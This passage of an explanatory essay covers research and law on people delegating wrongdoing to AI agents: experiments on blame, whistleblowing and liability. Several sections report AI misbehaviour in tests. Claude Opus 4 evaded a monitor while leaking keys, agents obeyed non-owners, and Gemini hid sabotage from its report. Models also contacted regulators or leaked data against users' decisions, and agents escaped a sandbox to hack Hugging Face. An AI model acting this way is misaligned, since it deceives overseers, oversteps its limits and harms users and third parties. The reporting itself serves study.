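One model may therefore refuse to help an employee with a false expense claim while another complies immediately. Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the scores will soon be out of date. But a principal needs only one capable model that complies, and can choose from all of them, including open-weight models.

### If somebody else sees the request

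When a machine replaces an accomplice who might have refused, an honest bystander could still act as a check. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, tested this with another version of the die-roll task, in which cheating could take money from a charity. They had 600 principals tell either a human agent or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy. Principals made more unethical requests of AI agents than of human agents, and the charity lost more money when the agent was an AI. The earlier experiments with a profit dial had no human agents for comparison. This result suggests that people do make more unethical requests of a machine than of a person when they only have to set a goal.

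The researchers then showed the instructions to 300 observers, who could pay some of their own money to flag one. A flag took the principal's gain and gave it to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag the more unethical requests, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI agent had received the request. A multi-country field study, *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, likewise found that people say they are more willing to report wrongdoing they consider serious. Because AI agents received worse requests, observers flagged those requests more often, and this offset all of the extra harm to the charity.

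The result depends mainly on somebody seeing the instruction. Any human assistant who receives a dishonest request is a potential whistleblower. When an employee types the request to an AI agent instead, there may be nobody else who sees it, although the software may keep a record that nobody reads. The experiment gave both kinds of request an observer, so it did not test the effect of removing the observer, which delegation to an AI agent tends to do.

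In the worked example, a refund fraud with little chance of tracing had a gain of 10 and costs of 6. If a flag wipes out the gain, the thief gives up only when observers flag more than 40% of such instructions. If observers flag 80% of the fraudulent instructions they see, they would have to see more than half of them all, which in most offices would mean reading a large share of everything employees type.

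Flagging was also easier in the experiment than it would be at work. The observers knew what they would lose by flagging and that it would succeed, and they did not have to face an angry manager. They were judging a stated preference for profit over accuracy, whereas a colleague who flagged a vaguer instruction at work might be accusing an innocent person.

### Unreliable accomplices

AI agents make mistakes of their own. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one together while another model monitored it for suspicious behavior. In one test it had to leak a single access key while arranging a meeting. It emailed the key unencrypted, along with four others it hadn't been asked to leak. Claude Opus 4 never completed the harmful task undetected when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it did so in 19% of attempts when the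 monitor could not. Newer models may be better at avoiding detection.

An AI agent may also obey the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos (2026)* describes tests in which AI agents largely complied when people other than their owners asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails, as long as the request did not look harmful. A colleague who suspected wrongdoing could obtain a principal's secrets in the same way. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment and left this out of its report. When a fictional manager asked it direct questions, it gave a full account, including the name of the file it had planted. An accomplice that answers questions so readily is a liability to the wrongdoer, although investigators would have to check its answers because models sometimes invent things.

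### AI agents that report their users

Some AI agents have gone further and reported wrongdoing without being asked. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company and found plans to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Without consulting the user, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the inspector general of the health department, and copied in a financial regulator and a news organisation. Its system prompt included the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme behaviour with subtler prompts.

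AI agents also reported Marcus in some runs. In one, GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notice, then found an internal document that warned against mentioning the $217,000 to investors. It passed the facts to the lawyer. It also warned investors not to rely on the notice, even though Marcus had told it to stop. In the same scenario, GPT-5.5 helped with the fraud in some runs, refused in others and reported Marcus in at least one. A cautious fraudster might find this unpredictability more worrying than a model that always refuses.

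In a separate scenario about a fictional AI company publishing a misleading safety result, the AI agent sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only 9 of 260 runs, or about 3%. This count excludes cases where it only encouraged a person to leak. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes one such case, in which a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude Opus 4.5 that he had decided to proceed. Claude accepted his decision, but later gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her word a message to outside researchers.

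All of these reports happened in simulations. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. Both points are fair, and they apply equally to the tests in which models helped with fraud. The simulations show that current models can report a user, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often one would do so in a real office.

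Developers do not want their models to report wrongdoing. According to Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules require a model to refuse illegal requests but forbid it to enforce the law, including by whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. A model that follows either set of rules resembles a human helper who refuses and then keeps quiet, though its provider may still report the user.

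The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers*, by contrast, proposes that AI systems used by AI companies in their own research and monitoring should report financial misconduct, theft or breaches of safety rules that they come across while working on other tasks. They could report through internal or external channels. An AI agent sees the files and has no career to lose, so the retaliation that silences human employees would not deter it. If AI agents take over work in which a human assistant might have noticed a fraud, their reporting would restore part of the risk of exposure that offenders used to face.

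The main objection to AI agents reporting wrongdoing is that many reports could be false. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire when an AI agent has incomplete or misleading information, and most AI agents see only part of the situation. Fraud is also rare. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an AI agent reports half of the fraudulent tasks and only 0.5% of the honest ones. In 100,000 tasks, it would make 50 correct reports and about 500 false ones, so more than nine in ten reports would accuse an innocent person. Someone could also plant forged documents where a rival's AI agent would find them.

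Regulators might struggle to tell well-founded reports from weak ones. Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* considers what will happen when people use AI to prepare tips for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Complaints do not have to be accurate, so companies could file many weakly supported ones against competitors, and busy SEC staff might rely even more on the few law firms they already know. AI agents that filed reports on their own initiative would further increase the number staff have to review.

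Users object as well. VentureBeat reported a backlash against Anthropic after the tests of Claude Opus 4 became public. Honest users may not want an assistant that could misread a file and write to the police. Someone planning wrongdoing who heard the same news could switch to an open-weight model and remove its access to email. Reporting would then catch mainly careless or impulsive offenders, though these might include an employee who asks for a false claim on impulse.

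Sending reports only to the employer's compliance staff would make a false alarm less damaging, because someone could check the facts before anyone outside heard the accusation. It would not help when the people in charge are the offenders, as in the pharmaceutical company. According to Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a company that forbade its human employees to contact regulators would get into trouble with those regulators, but it is unclear whether disabling an AI agent's ability to contact them should count as the same offence or as an ordinary software setting.

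## How other people blame and punish those who delegate

Suppose somebody reports the false expense claim, and the whole office learns that an AI agent invented the client dinner. The consequences for the employee still depend partly on how colleagues react. They may stop trusting the employee, or they may decide that the software went further than the employee intended. If people are more lenient toward those who delegate, delegating benefits them even when everyone knows they were involved.

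In the worked example, the sanction s is 30. Suppose 10 of this is contempt from friends and colleagues, who show half as much contempt to someone who used an AI agent. Then s falls to 25, and with a 0.2 chance of punishment the expected sanction falls from 6 to 5. The reduction is small because most offenders in the example escape notice anyway. But some wrongs happen in the open, such as a manager using software to cheat staff out of overtime pay. The manager is almost certain to face contempt, so the same leniency lowers the expected sanction by nearly the full 5.

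### Punishing people who use a go-between

Economists measure leniency by letting people pay to punish each other. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a principal, a potential delegate and two receivers. The principal could choose a fair split of 20 points, which gave everyone 5, or an unfair split, which gave the principal and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The principal could also hand the choice to the delegate, who had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to remove up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

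Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from principals who chose the unfair split themselves. When a delegate chose it, receivers took 3.96 points from the delegate and only 1.31 from the principal. Delegating was therefore the most profitable option for principals, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

Principals seem to have anticipated this. The share who delegated was 17% when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% when receivers could. In a ten-round version, receivers did not become stricter with principals who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

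The delegate in this game could have chosen to be fair, so it was reasonable to blame them. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested a go-between who had nothing left to decide. One player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it. Selling it for the full $10 left the buyer with nothing to share, so the poorer player got nothing either way. A fourth player, who could reduce the first player's earnings, took an average of $5.22 from people who kept the $10 and $4.30, about 18% less, from people who sold the right for $10.

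The leniency shrank as the selfishness became milder, and was gone once the amount the first player kept fell to $7. Only 28 of the 64 punishers were harsher on direct selfishness more often than they were harsher on indirect selfishness. In one variant of the game, the first player could allow somebody else to take money, and punishers showed no clear leniency. In another, the go-between had to take money from the receiver and pass it on, much as an AI agent might on a thief's orders. The punishment for gaining $10 in that variant fell from $7.67 to $6.38, though only 24 people took part.

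*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* similarly reports that punishers took less from selfish principals who acted through an intermediary than from those who acted directly, even though delegating ruled out a fair outcome. Punishers took more from the intermediary, who could not have made the outcome fair.

In these games, the punishers could see exactly who had done what. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) tested a less clear case, in which a drug company sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company raised the price to $9. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher meant more unethical, they rated its conduct 6.85 on average. Others read that the company sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. They rated the original company's conduct 5.05, although this arrangement hurt patients more. People who compared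 the two cases side by side thought selling the rights was worse.

A further experiment with 518 people kept the final price at $9 in every version:

| What the drug company did | Unethical, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sold the rights to a company that raised the price | 5.85 |
| Sold the rights, knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 |
| Hired another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 |

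In the last version, the drug company had complete control and kept the profit, yet about half of the leniency remained. The leniency almost vanished when a separate group rated all four versions together. People also judged the sale more harshly when they first read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press than when they read this afterwards.

Colleagues who hear about the expense claim usually won't be able to compare the employee with one who typed the lie in person. So they are likely to judge like the people who read only one version, and to be more lenient than they would be on reflection. However, rating a company has no consequences for the rater, so these ratings may not predict whom people would actually punish.

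### When the delegate is a machine

In another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the principal could leave the choice to a very simple machine, a computerised die that everyone knew would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 4.64 points from principals who chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 from those who got it from the die. Leaving the choice to the die thus reduced punishment, but much less than delegating to a person did.

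Delegating to a die also reduced total punishment. When a human delegate was unfair, receivers took about 5.3 points in total from the principal and delegate, roughly what they took when the principal was unfair. When a die roll produced the unfair outcome, the total fell from 5.0 to 3.7 points because receivers could not take points from the die.

When people punish someone less for delegating to a machine, they may direct their anger at others instead. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites these attacks as a possible sign that people look for somebody to punish when a machine does harm.

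They ran their own experiment to test whether a machine protects the person who delegates to it. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if someone else received a bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. Participants could raise or cut the pay of whoever had made this choice for them by up to 4 euros.

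| Whose mistake lost the bonus | Group with human delegates | Group with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| The delegate's | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

Principals fared significantly better when the algorithm failed than when they failed themselves, and there was no such difference with human delegates. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to avoid punishment, but the evidence is weak. Every average in the table is a reward, so using the algorithm at most increased the principal's reward. The researchers also did not test whether the algorithm and human-delegate groups differed. The extra leniency for using an algorithm was about 35 cents, and the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 27 cents, so chance could easily explain it.

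No one in this experiment had tried to cheat, either. A principal who relied on an algorithm as accurate as a person had made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. People may forgive that and still condemn someone who wanted a false claim to be made.

Participants did not exploit any leniency. Of those offered the algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a person, and this difference could also be due to chance. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which suggests they were trying to win the bonus for the other person. But they made the decision only once, whereas the Zurich principals delegated more as they gained experience. People who use AI agents every day might therefore learn what they can do without being punished.

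Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a dictator game to study a milder form of delegation, in which people share a decision with a machine. According to Feier and colleagues, participants felt about as guilty and as responsible as when they shared the decision with a person, and were, if anything, slightly less selfish. These feelings reflect how decision-makers saw themselves, and onlookers may see them differently.

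*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined how people punish clearly selfish behavior. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the two options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how many of their own points, up to 20, to spend on punishing the decision-makers. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

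| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent, human adviser | Points spent, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share with the charity | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without advice, the average punishment was 5.41 points. Bad advice reduced the punishment for selfishness by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or from GPT-4. The sample was large enough that a true difference between the two of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

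The evaluators did hold selfish people slightly more responsible when they had followed advice from GPT-4 rather than from a human. On a scale from 0, where the decision-maker is fully responsible, to 100, where the adviser is, the average was 35.7 for GPT-4's advice and 37.8 for human advice. The gap is small, the researchers treated the question as exploratory, and nobody paid to act on the difference.

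Ignoring good advice made the punishment harsher. If colleagues ever saw the log, they might therefore have less sympathy for an employee who overrode an AI agent's objection to a false claim than for one whose agent complied at once. But unlike someone who delegates, a person who gets advice still makes the choice, which may be why the source of the advice mattered so little. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers who were fined $1,000 to $15,000 after relying on AI tools, but those lawyers had signed and filed the documents themselves.

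Using a machine could attract extra disapproval. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how appropriate various ways of dividing money were. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, so their answers reflect what people take the social norm to be. Participants rated splits as less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when the person did. They also thought it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's, even though rejecting it left both sides with nothing.

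### Harmless goals and criminal orders

None of these experiments had an AI agent commit a crime. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and the owners lose money. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

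| Version of the story | User: blame | AI: blame | User: cause | AI: cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

A user who set a harmless goal got 43% less blame than one who ordered the crime. Asking for money also appears to have added no blame, since users' blame was about 50 even when the AI came up with the whole plan. An employee who tells an AI agent to recover as much as possible for last month would want colleagues to see that instruction as a harmless goal.

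Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. When an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, participants gave the person 87 for blame and the AI 57. The person got about 87 whether they gave the order or carried it out. They cite earlier research on crimes involving two people, which generally found that observers saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. An obedient AI agent may therefore take less of the blame than a human accomplice would, although none of Carro and Lagnado's stories had people in both roles.

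When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the user's part lower but did not excuse the AI. Splitting the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out reduced the blame on a user with a harmless goal from 50 to 28, but blame on a user who had ordered the hacking stayed around 90. Passing a task between several AI agents may therefore reduce the principal's blame, at least when the principal appears innocent, as well as making the act harder to trace.

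That appearance may be false. Participants read in the stories exactly what the user had asked for, while colleagues may have only the employee's word for it. A principal who wanted the crime can later claim to have set a harmless goal.

### When a machine excuses its principal

Intent explains many of these differences. The user who ordered the hacking meant harm and got most of the blame. The people who followed selfish advice chose to be selfish, and it did not matter who had advised them. The principals in the German puzzle experiment meant well, and the people who lost money because of them still rewarded them.

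But people react to the result as well as to intent. In the Zurich game, receivers took 1.31 points from principals whose delegate turned out to be unfair and only 0.24 from those whose delegate turned out to be fair, although the principals had made the same decision. An employee who gives an AI agent a reckless instruction will probably not be blamed if the agent happens to file an honest claim.

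Foreseeability, or how far someone could have predicted the harm, usually varies with intent, so its effect is hard to test separately. One version of the story with a developer helps separate the two. The developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, and the user then ordered the hacking. Participants thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm, but they blamed the user more. Foresight still matters when intent is unclear, as participants judged the drug company somewhat more harshly when it knew what the buyer would do.

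Control is the third candidate, and Bartling and Fischbacher propose a way to measure it. Let u be the chance of the bad outcome that an observer expected before anyone acted, and v the chance once the principal has delegated. If the bad outcome then happens, the principal's share of the responsibility is

(v − u) / (1 − u)

The principal's share of responsibility is the amount by which delegating raised the chance of the bad outcome, or zero if delegating lowered it. The delegate is responsible for the rest. Across the one-round games with punishment, this measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for the principal's or delegate's intention and 21% for the outcome alone.

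If the formula is right, a principal who gives an order bears more of the blame when the agent is more likely to obey. Suppose that u is 0.1. In the die-roll task, human agents cheated fully on request at a rate of 0.42, and using that rate for v makes the principal's share 0.36. With GPT-4's rate of 0.93, the share is 0.92. If the instruction "recover as much as possible" raises the chance of a false claim only to 0.3, the share is 0.22. This matches the bank-hacking stories, in which the user got most of the blame for giving an order and much less for setting a harmless goal.

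The size of the leniency in the other experiments fits this account fairly well. The measures differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Delegate | Reduction compared with acting directly |
|---|---|
| Person free to choose (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 69% |
| Computerised die (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 36% |
| Buyer with nothing left to decide (Coffman) | 18% |
| Contractor following the company's terms (Paharia and colleagues) | 11% |

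Control does not explain the last two rows, where the delegate had no real choice and the principal would bear nearly all of the responsibility under the formula. Coffman notes that punishment fell even when the go-between was completely passive. People seem to punish the principal somewhat less merely because someone else is in the chain, and an AI agent that files a false claim on request might have the same effect. On these figures, the reduction would be perhaps a tenth to a fifth, far less than the half assumed at the start.

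A vague instruction could earn a larger discount, but the discount may not last. The first time an AI agent invents a client dinner on an expense claim, the employee can say that nobody could have expected it. An employee who notices the invented dinner, keeps the money and gives the same instruction the next month knows what it is likely to produce. v has risen although the instruction has not changed, and colleagues who learn of both claims have good reason to treat the second instruction as an order to invent expenses.

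## Who is legally liable for what an AI agent does

A court has to apply stricter rules than colleagues, who may forgive an employee whose AI agent invented a client dinner. For most crimes, prosecutors must prove a forbidden act and a guilty mind, meaning the state of mind the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives the example of taking a bicycle without asking, which is theft if the rider means to keep it but not if the rider means to return it after a short trip.

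An AI agent can separate the act from the guilty mind. When the agent submits the false claim, the employee may have a guilty mind but has not submitted anything, and the agent is software, which in law cannot have a guilty mind.

### Acting through somebody else

An English court faced a version of this problem in a sixteenth-century case that Krook retells. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife was an innocent agent, the legal term for a person who carries out a crime without knowing it. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had not given the child the apple himself.

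Someone who knowingly helps with a crime or encourages it is an accessory, and English courts can punish an accessory as if they had committed the crime. Very little encouragement is needed. In 1997 the Court of Appeal gave the example of a husband who hears that another man plans to kill his wife and replies "oh goody". But an accessory must know the essential facts of the crime, so a tasker who rents a van without knowing it is for a robbery is not an accessory.

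Some offences, such as criminal damage, require only recklessness, which in English law means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The people in the "moral wiggle room" experiment who never checked what a stranger would receive would probably not meet this test, because the odds were even and they only chose not to press the button that would have told them.

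### When the principal orders the crime

A principal who plainly orders a crime gains little legal protection by using an AI agent. If the employee types "invent a client dinner and claim 400 dollars", the message is evidence of a guilty mind. A court could treat the AI agent like Saunders's wife or, more simply, as a tool. The employee would be guilty of fraud either way. Krook reaches the same conclusion about a user who has an AI agent plan a bank robbery. If a tasker knowingly commits the crime, the principal is an accessory.

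Nerantzi and Sartor describe a real case involving simpler software. Navinder Sarao used a trading program to mislead other traders by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Nerantzi and Sartor say this triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US markets lost about a trillion dollars in 20 minutes. The program left a trail that led the authorities to his bedroom in his parents' house in Britain. The software placed the orders only on his instructions, so his intention was not in doubt.

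If an AI agent commits a worse crime than the one its principal ordered, the principal may have a stronger defence than Krook suggests. Krook relies on a 1985 ruling that made a person liable for an accomplice's further crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence that the person intended the further crime. If English courts treat AI agents in a similar way, someone who orders a small fraud and gets a large one will not be liable for the large one merely because they foresaw it as a possibility.

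Using an AI agent may also help a principal avoid a conspiracy charge. Prosecutors can charge people with conspiracy for agreeing to commit a crime, even if they never commit it, but the agreement needs at least two people. Someone who plans a robbery only with an AI agent has nobody to conspire with, so prosecutors would normally have to wait until the plan had gone far enough to count as an attempt.

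### Three harder cases

In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires taskers to register a company and organise meetings, and the user is shocked to find out. The user's prompt led to the crime, but the prosecution fails because the user did not have a guilty mind. The developer did not foresee the scheme, and the taskers are guilty only if they knew what they were helping to build.

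An employee who asks an AI agent to "recover as much as possible" could use the same defence, but it has limits. England's Fraud Act covers a false statement if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue. An employee who suspects that the agent invents expenses may therefore have a guilty mind even without being sure that it does. Someone who notices a mistaken payment and decides to keep it can be guilty of theft, even if they were innocent when the agent filed the claim.

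An honest employee could have typed the same instruction, so prosecutors would need other evidence of a guilty mind, such as earlier false claims that the employee saw and kept quiet about.

In the second scenario, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. The prosecution fails before it has to prove either element, because there is nobody to charge. Krook lists the attack on the matplotlib maintainer as a case of an AI agent exceeding its instructions, but it fits this scenario better, since nobody has established who the principal was or what they wanted. He also warns that taskers might be the only people the police can find, which would give the police a strong incentive to hold them responsible. A tasker's messages might at least contain some evidence about the principal, such as the AI agent mentioning that its user had asked for something different.

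In the third scenario, a user instructs several AI agents, which instruct others, which hire taskers. Krook imagines one tasker buying fertiliser, another buying a backpack and a third renting storage space for a terrorist attack. Each task is legal, and a tasker who knows about only one of them has no guilty mind. A user who set up the chain to commit the attack is still guilty, however many AI agents it includes. If the user wanted something lawful, the prosecution fails because there is no guilty mind, as with the pyramid scheme. A developer could also argue that nobody can foresee how several companies' models will behave together.

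| Case | Principal | Taskers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the crime | Guilty | Guilty if they knew | No intention, but possibly negligent |
| Lawful goal, criminal means | No guilty mind | Guilty if they knew | No guilty mind |
| Anonymous user | Nobody to charge | Guilty if they knew | Fault hard to prove without records |
| Chain of AI agents and taskers | Guilty only if they wanted a crime | No guilty mind if each knew only an innocent part | Harm hard to foresee |

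Krook's full analysis covers five scenarios with four parties in each, counting the AI agent as a party. Of the 20 combinations, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. These counts overstate the problem because five of the nine combinations without liability involve the AI agent itself, which no court can convict, and because one guilty person is enough for a conviction.

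### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which nobody is responsible. As Krook summarises his argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer cannot predict or control. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

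Nerantzi and Sartor study the criminal version, which they call "hard AI crime". In their example, an AI trader told only to maximise profit discovers spoofing on its own. No human intended the manipulation or could reasonably have foreseen it. They argue that the software can have an intention in a limited sense, because it selects spoofing as a means to an end, but it cannot respond to moral reasons and so does not deserve blame.

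It is debatable whether this gap is a fault in the law. Nerantzi and Sartor say that a harm for which nobody is to blame may be a tragedy, but it isn't a crime, and no guilty person has escaped. However, the law fails to deter such harms, and some guilty people will escape by pretending that they didn't expect what their AI agents did.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Strict liability is the most direct answer, because it makes people liable for harm whatever their state of mind. Krook proposes it for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose AI agents endanger society as a whole. He compares users to keepers of dangerous species, who must pay under Britain's Animals Act for the harm their animals do, even if the keepers were careful.

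Strict liability would make it easier to punish dishonest principals. In the earlier example of an employee whose false claim has come to light, prosecutors had a 0.5 chance of proving intent, so the expected sanction was 15. If they did not have to prove intent, the expected sanction would be the full 30.

Strict liability would also penalize honest users for their agents' errors. Suppose an AI agent saves an honest employee effort worth 0.2 on each claim but gets 1 claim in 50 wrong, and the employer discovers half of the errors. With a sanction of 30, the expected sanction per claim is 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.3, so the employee is better off not using the agent. Cutting the sanction to 5 where nobody can prove intent would lower the expected sanction to 0.05 and make the agent worth using again, but it would not deter a fraudster who expects to gain 10.

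Nerantzi and Sartor note that economists defend the requirement of intent because, without it, the law would discourage useful activities that occasionally cause harm. Many criminal lawyers also object on principle to convicting people who did nothing blameworthy. Both objections are weaker in civil cases, where the defendant pays compensation but does not get a criminal record.

### Recklessness about known risks

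A narrower rule would punish principals only if they ignored a risk they knew about, so more people would become liable as the dangers of AI agents became better known. For example, someone who had read about the tests in which AI agents altered company records would find it harder to claim they didn't know their own agent might do the same.

A user may know that AI agents sometimes break the law without knowing that a particular agent is likely to commit fraud. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss the view that releasing a machine one knows to be unpredictable is itself blameworthy, but they point out that courts might still excuse the user if the benefits of such machines outweigh their risks. A test based on what the user actually knew would also favour people who avoid learning about the dangers. Krook would therefore ask what an ordinary person would foresee, which brings the test closer to negligence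 and could again make honest users who know little about AI liable.

Krook also suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. Doing so would be strong evidence of a guilty mind in most cases, but safety researchers bypass guardrails to find weaknesses. Such a law would also miss many people who cheat, because in the experiments on delegated cheating, GPT-4 usually obeyed dishonest instructions without anyone bypassing its guardrails.

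### Holding companies responsible

A company can cause harm without any one employee intending or foreseeing it. English law has traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the few senior people who direct a company, which makes it hard to convict a large one. Krook recommends an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers the company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A developer that released an AI agent with little testing and few safeguards could then be reckless even if no single manager was.

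Since September 2025, large organisations in Britain have also faced an offence of failing to prevent fraud. An organisation can be guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. But the offence requires a person to have committed fraud, so if an AI agent makes up a false statement that no human intended or suspected, there may be no fraud for the organisation to have failed to prevent.

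Nerantzi and Sartor doubt that corporate liability will settle who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, because legal systems disagree about whether a company can commit a crime. It generally can in English-speaking countries, but not under German criminal law. Corporate liability would also do little about a person committing fraud from home with an open-weight model.

### Deterring the machine

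Nerantzi and Sartor propose deterring the AI agent itself instead of looking for someone to blame. They use Becker's theory of crime, which describes people imperfectly but might fit a machine built to maximise expected utility. The machine would count a penalty against an action when choosing what to do, though it would not suffer or need to feel guilty.

In their example, spoofing earns an AI trader 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages its reputation. Honest trading earns 2. With a 0.2 chance of detection, the expected value of spoofing is

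0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

so the trader manipulates the market. A penalty of 100 on detection changes this to

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

and it trades honestly. In fact, any penalty above 38 would be enough. But if the chance of detection were only 0.05, spoofing would still be worth 4.9 with a penalty of 100, and the trader would go back to it.

One objection to the proposal is that a machine that multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection can reduce its expected penalty by hiding what it does, just as a human offender can. A flat ban on spoofing would not give it that incentive. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that developers could build machines that follow rules, but they think a machine that weighs penalties would be simpler. It could also break a contract and pay damages when that leaves everybody better off.

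Most current AI agents run on language models, which have no explicit list of costs and benefits for a legislator to adjust. The tests with purchasing chatbots suggest that a penalty written into the instructions might influence one model but not another.

Someone also has to install the penalty, and a thief with an open-weight model would leave it out. A Max Planck Institute project that develops the idea therefore proposes punishing human principals who fail to give their AI agents a mechanism for complying with the law, or who delegate to them carelessly. This would make a person liable again, but would also bring back the problem of deciding how careful an honest user has to be.

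Others have suggested punishing the AI agent. Krook rejects this because a user could start again in a new chat, and a penalty on the whole model would affect every other user's copy.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) confirms that it applies to civil actions, so it does not create criminal liability. Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

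The word "used" means that California's rule applies to ordinary people who direct an AI agent as well as to developers. If an employer sued over a false expense claim, the employee could not argue in defense that the AI agent acted alone. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The employer would still have to prove the rest of the case, and the employee could argue that nobody could have foreseen the false claim. In a negligence case, that argument may be nearly as useful to the employee as the banned one.

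The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer in December 2026. It is not law, and its liability clause is aimed at developers, so the clause would not by itself make a dishonest user easier to punish.

The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A separate directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers injuries and damage to private property but not purely financial losses, so a shop that paid out on false refund claims could not rely on it. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI in 2025 that raised the possibility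 of making some AI systems legal persons but did not recommend it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers during an OpenAI test, although nobody had told them to. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to work in, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and says they accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

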